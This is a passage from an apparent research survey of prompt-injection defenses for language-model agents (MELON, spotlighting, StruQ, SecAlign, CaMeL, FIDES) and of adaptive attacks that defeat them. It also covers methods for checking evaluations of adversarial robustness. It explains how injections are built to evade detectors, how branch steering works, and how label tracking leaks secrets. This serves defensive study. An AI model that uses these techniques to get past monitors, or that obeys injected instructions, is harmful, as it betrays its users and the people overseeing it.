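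Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. They assigned the target model either sentiment classification or spam detection, and the attacker had to make it do the other task. The attack evaded the detector in every case, and the model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as without a defense.

Their example does not mention a key. It redefines the task so that judging sentiment becomes a step in deciding whether a text is spam. Liu and colleagues had warned that their detector was less effective when the injected task was the same as the user's, because such an attack only has to change the answer. An attacker who redefines the user's task can make it unclear whether the injected task is the same or different. The detector tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a key, which only roughly indicates whether the text will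 mislead another model on a different task.

### Running the agent a second time with another task

MELON protects agents that use tools such as email or banking. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, started from the observation that a successful injection makes an agent's next action depend on the injected text and hardly at all on what the user asked. To detect this, MELON runs the agent twice:

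1. In the original run, the agent works on the user's task and reads data from its tools.
2. In the masked run, the agent receives the same data, but a neutral task such as summarising it replaces the user's request.
3. MELON stores the tool calls from the masked run and compares them with those from the original run, using a numerical measure of how similar they are in meaning.
4. If a call in the original run is similar enough to a stored one, MELON stops the agent before it acts.

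For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of tomorrow's meetings, and one calendar entry contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger. If the agent tries to send that email in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four fixed styles of injection on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B, but roughly doubled the number of model calls. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 68% of user tasks with MELON, compared with 80% without it. All nine false alarms with GPT-4o came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website.

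In 73% of the 66 examined attacks that got past MELON, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's written response, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it ignores such responses. In another 15%, the original run already had information that the masked run had to look up, so their tool calls didn't match.

Their mathematical guarantee concerns a version with n different neutral tasks. Let μ be the average similarity between the original and masked runs during an attack, and θ the threshold for raising an alarm. If μ is above θ, then

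P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%. But the attacker can lower μ by writing an injection that takes effect only when the agent is working on a real task. If μ falls to 0.3, the chance of *catching* the attack is at most 0.03% by the same inequality. Adding more neutral tasks then makes detection even less likely. SmoothLLM's guarantee also depends on a quantity the attacker can influence.

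The search attack by Nasr and colleagues found injections of this kind, and it usually succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. On Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate without that knowledge was 76%, because trial and error turned up injections that worked in the original run but not in the masked one. When the attacker knew MELON's design and code, the rate rose to 95%, because the search soon found injections whose effect changes when the agent appears to be summarising. Human contestants produced another 69 successful injections.

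Some attacks may pass the comparison without any such condition. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injections that add an action from those that alter an action the user wanted. In one example, a user asks an agent to collect dinner money from friends, and an attacker's payment note makes the agent request $300 from one friend instead of $31. The masked run lacks the user's task, so it may never produce a payment request to compare. The malicious call depends on both the user's task and the injected text, whereas MELON's test assumes that it depends on the injected text alone.

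Wang and colleagues built a tool that turns ordinary agent tests into tests of prompt injection with adaptive attacks. They applied it to three agent tests and evaluated defenses including MELON. None combined strong security with good performance on the user's tasks.

### Noise that comes with a theorem

Random values can provide a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Randomized smoothing runs an existing classifier on many copies of the submitted image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. The software draws the noise after the attacker has submitted the image.

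Let A be the most likely label for a noisy copy of the image x, with probability pA, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the label A to every image within a Euclidean distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −1.28, so

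R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works by limiting the attacker's influence. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. The move is ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations in the direction of δ, and there is no difference in any other direction. Even for the classifier that is most sensitive to this move,

P(A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and P(B) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

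In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation. A's probability is then at least 61%, and B's is at most 39%. The two limits meet at 50% when the length reaches 0.64, which is R.

Random resizing, like smoothing, draws its values independently of the attacker, and in both defenses the attacker may know the distribution. But smoothing also limits how far a small change to the image can shift the distribution of the classifier's inputs. Expectation over transformation shifts the average result over many draws, and the theorem limits how far any attack can shift that average.

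The guarantee requires fresh randomness. If a developer reused the same 1,000 noise patterns for every image, an attacker who obtained them could search for an image that f misclassifies with those patterns, and the theorem would no longer apply.

The defender also can't calculate pA exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. If f labels all of 1,000 noisy copies A, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all agree, R rises only to about 1.9. The guarantee therefore requires many evaluations of f, and it has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

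The guarantee also covers only small perturbations. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about three brightness levels out of 256. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, well outside the guarantee. In a colour image 224 pixels on a side, a perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly changes each value by less than half a brightness level. More noise would increase R if pA stayed the same, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, and heavier noise makes it harder for f to classify the image.

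The theorem leaves open whether larger perturbations succeed. It also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean distance. Placing a white sticker 5 pixels on a side on a black background changes the image by a distance of 8.7. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can also change it by a large distance, even though it looks the same to a person. If the smoothed classifier mislabels an image, the theorem guarantees the same wrong label for nearby images.

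Text has no agreed measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Even a guarantee that held for up to, say, five changed words would be little use against an attacker who writes the entire email.

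## Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's instructions and plan

MELON looks for signs that injected text has already changed what an agent is about to do. Other defenses try to prevent that change. They assume that an agent can read web pages, files and emails written by an attacker without changing what it sets out to do. Some instruct or train the model to treat outside text only as data. Others use ordinary software to keep the text away from the model that decides what to do.

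### Instructions and data in one prompt

An agent usually works in a loop. Its prompt starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to read a file. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and nothing forces it to treat some parts as instructions and others only as information.

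Telephone networks once had the same weakness. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) recall that early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2,600 Hz tone on the line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls until phone companies separated the control signals from the voice channel. Databases had a similar problem when programs pasted a user's text into a command, and the lasting solution was to send the two separately.

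Language models have no such separation, and researchers have exploited this in real products. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 demonstration in which injected text made Google's Bard chatbot leak data. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that an injection could extract data from Slack AI, an assistant for workplace messages.

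### Marking outside text and repeating the request

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, makes outside text look different from instructions. Its simplest version puts a marker before and after the text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Datamarking spreads the marker throughout the text, so "see you tomorrow" might become "see^you^tomorrow". A third version encodes the text in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read text encoded this way.

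Hines and colleagues tested these versions on 1,000 documents with injections that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents without a defense, more than half of the injections succeeded. Markers at either end of the document cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 made many mistakes when reading base64, so the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models.

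Hines and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker can imitate a fixed marker to make the untrusted section appear to end early, so they suggest drawing a new random marker for each prompt. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possible markers, which leaves the attacker almost no chance of guessing the right one. If the defense uses a simple substitution cipher, the attacker can submit scrambled text that the defender's software turns into a readable instruction.

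However, an attack may not need the marker. The model has to process the meaning of the marked text to summarise it, including any injected instructions, so the defense works only if the model doesn't follow them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. Like retokenization, this disrupts particular wordings, and an attacker can look for wordings it doesn't disrupt.

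Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defense. Human contestants produced 265 successful injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

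One of the successful injections against sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because an agent that believes the injection will do the attacker's task in order to fulfill that request.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ changes both the prompt format and the model. Software puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with extra instructions in the data section and correct responses that didn't follow them.

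The software can guarantee that an attacker never writes a reserved token, but the model learns to follow the boundary only from examples, so there is no guarantee that it will. In the StruQ team's tests, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but a gradient-optimised attack on a Llama model still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97% without the defense. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tried, often by imitating the developer's instructions in ordinary words.

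A later method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of responses. For a prompt x that contains an injection, y⁺ answers the user and y⁻ obeys the injection. Training minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻, relative to the original. Training directly rewards good behaviour only on the injections in the training set, so the defense depends on how well that behaviour generalises to other injections.

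Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign's training could teach models to ignore the user's own request. SecAlign had always placed its simulated injections at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained this way completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. When the team placed about half of the training injections at the start, it completed 84.5%.

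AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the resulting model, Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14.7% against the original Llama. But a gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time on another benchmark, and the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The Meta-SecAlign team acknowledges that its model is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

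| Defense | Static attacks | Adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | about 1% | over 95% |
| StruQ | under 2% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The StruQ figures come from a simpler test, in which the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses, including delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing, detectors and adversarial fine-tuning, on 100 cases of injections meant to harm the user directly or steal data. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense.

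Static attacks had looked much weaker, succeeding 56% of the time against an undefended agent based on Vicuna and 12% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning. Against an agent based on Llama 3, they succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defense, so a low rate for the defended agent would have been little evidence that the defense worked. These agents used small models, and the attacker knew all their parameters. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed no gradients and worked on larger models.

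### Writing the plan before reading the data

Marking, repetition and training all leave the attacker's text in the prompt the model uses to choose its next action. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A quarantined model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model plans and can use tools without ever reading that text.

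CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea further:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, before the agent has read any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable but does not see what is in it.
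4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use an example in which someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose the request includes John's address. The program then has three steps:

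1. Read today's calendar and store it as *events*.
2. Have the quarantined model format *events* and store the result as *message*.
3. Email *message* to John's address.

Suppose an attacker has sent a meeting invitation containing an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The instruction ends up in *events*, which the privileged model never reads. The quarantined model may follow it, but can only return text. The program has no step that opens files, and the address came from the user, so the worst the attacker can do is change what John reads.

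The labels matter when the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to the organiser of the three o'clock meeting instead. The address then comes from the calendar, and an attacker who wrote that entry could have put their own address in it. The program would run as planned and send the schedule to the attacker. CaMeL's policy can prevent this by requiring values such as a recipient or an amount to come from a trusted source. The interpreter would then block the email.

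The program p = P(u) depends only on the user's request u, and running it on the outside data d produces the values v = Q(p, d). Since P never receives d, an attacker who controls d cannot change the distribution of p. The program is therefore attacker-independent in the sense of noninterference, though the attacker can still influence the values. If the program has no conditions or loops that depend on d, the attacker cannot change the sequence of steps either.

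### What the attacker can still influence

Wrong answers can do harm without any extra tool call. If someone asks for a summary of their email, an injection can make the summary leave out an important message. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a milder case from TACIT, a similar defense. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had added a recommendation for another to the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although TACIT's policy allowed public reviews to reach the user.

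If the program uses outside data to choose which steps to run, the attacker can also influence that choice. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a program that covers many possible situations. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

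Many of these programs include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model returned the location of the fake notice's button. The agent clicked the button and went to the attacker's website. It had followed its program correctly. A policy on clicks would have been hard to write because the same click command can close a notice or delete a file. Checking the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not for another. The researchers also had a second model check the first one's answer, but an advertisement with carefully altered pixels got past both models.

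Untrusted text can change the program itself if the planner reads it. If a user copies text from an attacker's website into their request, that text becomes part of u and can change the program. Tool descriptions can also change it, because the planner needs to read them to know which tools it can call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes that user messages, tool descriptions and the developer's instructions are trustworthy. This assumption is risky if an agent can install tools from unknown suppliers.

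An agent's stored memory can carry untrusted text from one session to the next. For example, an agent might save a note based on a web page today and give it to the planner next week as background. The planner then reads the attacker's text without ever opening the page. To prevent this, the software has to save the note's labels with it and apply them when the agent reads the note again.

Finally, someone has to write the policy. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which compares seven defenses including CaMeL, required policies for each kind of action and decisions about which fields of each tool's results to trust. An attacker cannot change a policy that the developer fixes in advance, though the policy may still be wrong. Progent, another defense in the comparison, has a language model write the policy and can update it based on what tools return. This makes the policy more flexible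 but may also let outside text influence it.

### The cost in completed tasks

In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop in completed tasks varies considerably by type of work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

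Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured this drawback for FIDES, which tracks labels in a similar way but chooses one action at a time. One label records whether a value is trusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Another records who may read the value. If Ann, Bob and Chloe may read one document and Bob, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Bob and Chloe may read a summary of both. FIDES's policies can require that an important action depend only on trusted information and that a message go only to people allowed to read its contents.

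FIDES hides untrusted values from the planner, as CaMeL does. The planner can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and receive only the answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer but cannot put an instruction in it. An attacker who controls ten such answers could still choose among up to 1,024 courses of action, so the policy still has to make all of them safe.

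The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that two agents completed when there was no attack. Both used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent | Yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | No | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

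With the checks on, the basic agent became nearly useless on Slack tasks, because everything it did after reading one untrusted message counted as untrusted. Hiding untrusted values avoided much of this, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent in every category. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and replacing it with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

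A better model cannot fully remove this drawback. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read. Many banking tasks, for instance, asked it to open a file and follow the instructions inside. A user who makes such a request lets whoever wrote the file decide what the agent does. If a real bill and a forged one arrive by the same route, they have the same labels, and the policy has to allow both or block both. The software could ask the user to approve each payment, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and may approve a harmful one.

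The checks stopped every injection against both agents. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. However, the attacks were static, and the researchers had labeled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's injections used, whereas a developer has to assign the labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

Operating a computer through its screen is harder still for an agent that plans in advance. Foerster and colleagues gave their system 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense. The system completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts.

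*AgentDyn* (2026) tests whether defenses remain useful in more open-ended tasks. Its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, so it is a better test of usefulness than of security.

### Gaps in the label tracking

A policy check is only as reliable as the labels it uses. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL without the right label. In a simplified version of the first, a variable labeled public starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL relabels the variable as secret when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the variable stays "true" and keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high.

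The second leak comes from how CaMeL responds to errors. When a policy check blocks a program, software outside the label tracking can try again. Whether the check blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. For example, twenty comparisons are enough to find a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

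Both leaks need a program with suitable steps, which an attacker cannot normally add to CaMeL's plan. They are more serious if the attacker's text has reached the planner, for example because the user pasted it into the request. FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not leaks like these, in which an observer infers information from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

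Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, including values that depend on a choice between branches. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, even programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and a computer checked the proof. Some information can still leak through whether a program finishes. A developer can mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only with an explicit command that others can review.

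In AgentDojo's banking suite, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks, and injections succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

The search experiments by Nasr and colleagues excluded defenses that fix the plan in advance, so the experiments provide no evidence about CaMeL. An attacker who knows CaMeL's design would have little reason to try to add steps to the program and would instead look for harmful values that the policy allows.

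## Checking that an evaluation's attack is strong enough

An attack aimed at the wrong part of a defense will fail whether or not the defense works. For example, an attacker who tries to add steps to CaMeL's program will fail even if the policy would let a harmful value through. A failed attack may therefore mean either that no successful attack exists within the threat model or that the search missed one. Even many failed attacks cannot prove that a defense is robust, though one successful attack can refute that claim.

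A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defense is sound when the attack is better at finding flaws. Suppose that 10 of 100 new defenses are sound and 90 are flawed. If the attack defeats half of the flawed ones, 55 defenses survive, and only 10 of them (18%) are sound. If it defeats 99% of the flawed ones, about 11 survive, and 92% of those are sound. Evaluators rarely know the attack's detection rate, but they can look for signs that it is low, or measure it on a system they know to be flawed.

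### Results that should not occur

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a gradient attack is not working properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps | The longer attack is probably getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradients must be misleading |
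| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely, so the search is failing |
| Random sampling finds attack images that the gradient attack misses | Attack images exist nearby, but the gradient does not lead to them |
| A larger limit on changes does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed |

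Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros, showed the second sign. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack. They also reported that images computed on a different classifier, without using the defense's gradients, reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth stand-in for the encoding to reduce accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

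Other inconsistencies can reveal a mistake in the code. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector whose inventors had run projected gradient descent with two standard loss functions. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one and more than 32% with the other, although success rates for the two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. The inventors' code used the raw gradient instead of its sign. For the first loss, the raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier's confidence is high than when it is low, so the attack barely changed the images. A different attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector flagging any images.

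Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case of misleading gradients. An evaluation that shows none of these signs can still be too weak, for instance because its attack is aimed at the wrong goal.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from recent machine-learning conferences. The inventors had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, yet every defense proved weaker than claimed. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The new attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the inventors' own. Simple attacks help because it is easier to find out why they fail.

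An attack should normally target the whole defense, especially any step that processes the input before classification. In a complicated defense, however, often only one or two components matter, and an attack that concentrates on those can be stronger.

One example is ME-Net, a purifier that deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing values from the rest. The classifier is trained on images processed the same way. The original evaluation skipped the purifier when computing gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues were able to reproduce its results. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 35% for the ordinary version and 50% for a version with adversarial training.

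The inventors had dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack several times. But each gradient was still computed from a single random choice of pixels, which the defender was very unlikely to draw again. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at every step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%.

The second figure is worse than having no purifier, since adversarial training alone keeps the same type of classifier above 40% accuracy. This is probably because ME-Net's adversarial training used the weaker attack, so the classifier never learned to resist the images that a better attack finds.

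Tramèr and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining 15% accuracy. The method they studied for estimating missing pixels did very little, and its output was nearly the same as the image with pixels deleted. When they attacked the classifier without the purifier, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on damaged images had made it slightly robust. This suggests that a better attack on the full system would not reduce accuracy much further, which a failed attack on that system could not have shown by itself.

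How an attack averages over a defense's randomness also matters. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defenses, blends the submitted image with several randomly chosen ones and averages the classifier's outputs. Its inventors ran separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%, but averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% for the same classifier without the defense.

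### A loss that rewards the wrong thing

Even a perfect search fails if it optimises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One of the thirteen defenses shows how easy it is to choose an inconsistent loss. It has an ordinary classifier and a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image a dog, the dog detector decides whether to accept it.

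The inventors' attack first made the classifier give a wrong label and then maximised

maxᵢ hᵢ(x), over every class i except the true one,

where hᵢ(x) is the score from the detector for class i. Suppose the attacker has a picture of a cat that the classifier now labels a dog. If the truck detector happens to give the highest score among the wrong classes, the attack will raise that score further. The loss improves, but the dog detector still rejects the image.

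Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target label t, made the classifier give that label, and then raised only hₜ(x). They repeated this for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

They had expected this defense to survive because its design was simple and its evaluation was careful in most other ways. They thought their own figure was close to the truth because doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the design suggested misleading gradients. That is reasonable evidence, but more steps and restarts would not have exposed the original mistake, because they would only have optimised the wrong loss more thoroughly.

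### Planting attack images to test the attack

A more direct check is to run the attack on a system with a known flaw. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to build such a system from the defense itself:

1. Start with a clean image and make many randomly altered copies. Most are well inside the limit ε, and at least one is exactly at the limit.
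2. Keep the defended classifier except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to give the label 0 to the original and the inner copies, and the label 1 to the copies at the limit. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly.
3. Run the evaluation's attack on this modified classifier, starting from the clean image. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within ε that gets the label 1.

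At least one such image exists by construction, so if the attack finds none, the attack is too weak. The test score is the share of clean images for which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues required at least 95%. The modified classifier keeps nearly all of the defense, so anything in those layers that makes the gradients misleading should have the same effect in this test.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already defeated nine of the defenses in question, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to defeat the other two.

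One of these was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate it scored only 4%, because the evaluation code let part of the network keep updating while the attack ran, which changed the classifier. Fixing this and adding attack steps raised the score to 100% and lowered the defense's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. A detector needs two versions of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass just because the detector rarely flags anything on the new task. The detector accepts the planted images in the ordinary version and flags them in the inverted version, where the attacker has to find an image that gets flagged. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below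 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. In one, the attack worked but was given the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot catch this because the modified classifier labels every clean image correctly. In the other, the planted images were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attack's score with that of random sampling.

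An attack can also fail the test and still defeat the real defense, as four of the improved attacks did. One of them was the attack on the Honeypot defense described earlier, so an even stronger attack on that defense may exist. An attack has to pass the test before its failure to break a defense can be trusted, but passing does not show whether the defense is sound.

The method assumes a classifier with a simple last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues urge researchers whose models are built differently to develop their own versions. Language models would need a different construction because their prompts have no limit ε within which to plant an attack.

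### People and programs attacking language models

The search is harder for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that "harmful" has no formal definition that a program could optimise. They also note that many successful jailbreaks depend on social tricks or long conversations, which automated methods rarely find. For this reason, people have often outperformed programs at attacking language models, whereas on images a simple gradient attack usually beats any person.

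Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with human contestants on 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded.

The comparison favours people, because hundreds of contestants could try each scenario while the program had a single run. Results varied a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have done better. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. The program was therefore about as good as a strong individual contestant, but a large group found attacks that it missed.

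The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so more queries in the same run may add little. Restarting from a different point, or asking a person to try the attack, is a better check.

The average success rate of human attempts can be misleading. In one contest scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. Contestants differed greatly in skill, and those who had found a working injection often submitted shorter versions of it for extra points. To judge whether a defense can be defeated, it is better to check whether anyone succeeded.

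Static attacks gave almost no information about some models. AgentDojo's standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so no defense could have improved on that result. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model. An evaluation therefore needs an attack that works well without the defense; otherwise, the attack's failure is not evidence that the defense works.

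Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since the researchers know the likely weaknesses best. Nasr and colleagues also recommend making defenses easy for outsiders to test, and ask companies to tell human testers how the defense works.

### What changes after the first attempt

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing earlier results. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one, the defending model helps decide whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes text that may contain forged review scores. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the response to each attempt, but the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds.

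Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each model.

| Defending model | First round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier version of the study, by Jain and colleagues, reported success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising at the last round, so these figures are not upper bounds.

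On three scenarios, attackers who had 15 attempts and could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who had as many attempts but could not see that history won none, so more attempts alone do not explain the first group's success. A test that only repeats an attack prompt many times would have missed these failures.

In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the defending model started afresh in each round, but 31.5% when it remembered earlier rounds. A model that has just refused several suspicious requests may be more careful with the next one. If real attackers can open a new session at any time, a test within one long conversation will underestimate the risk.

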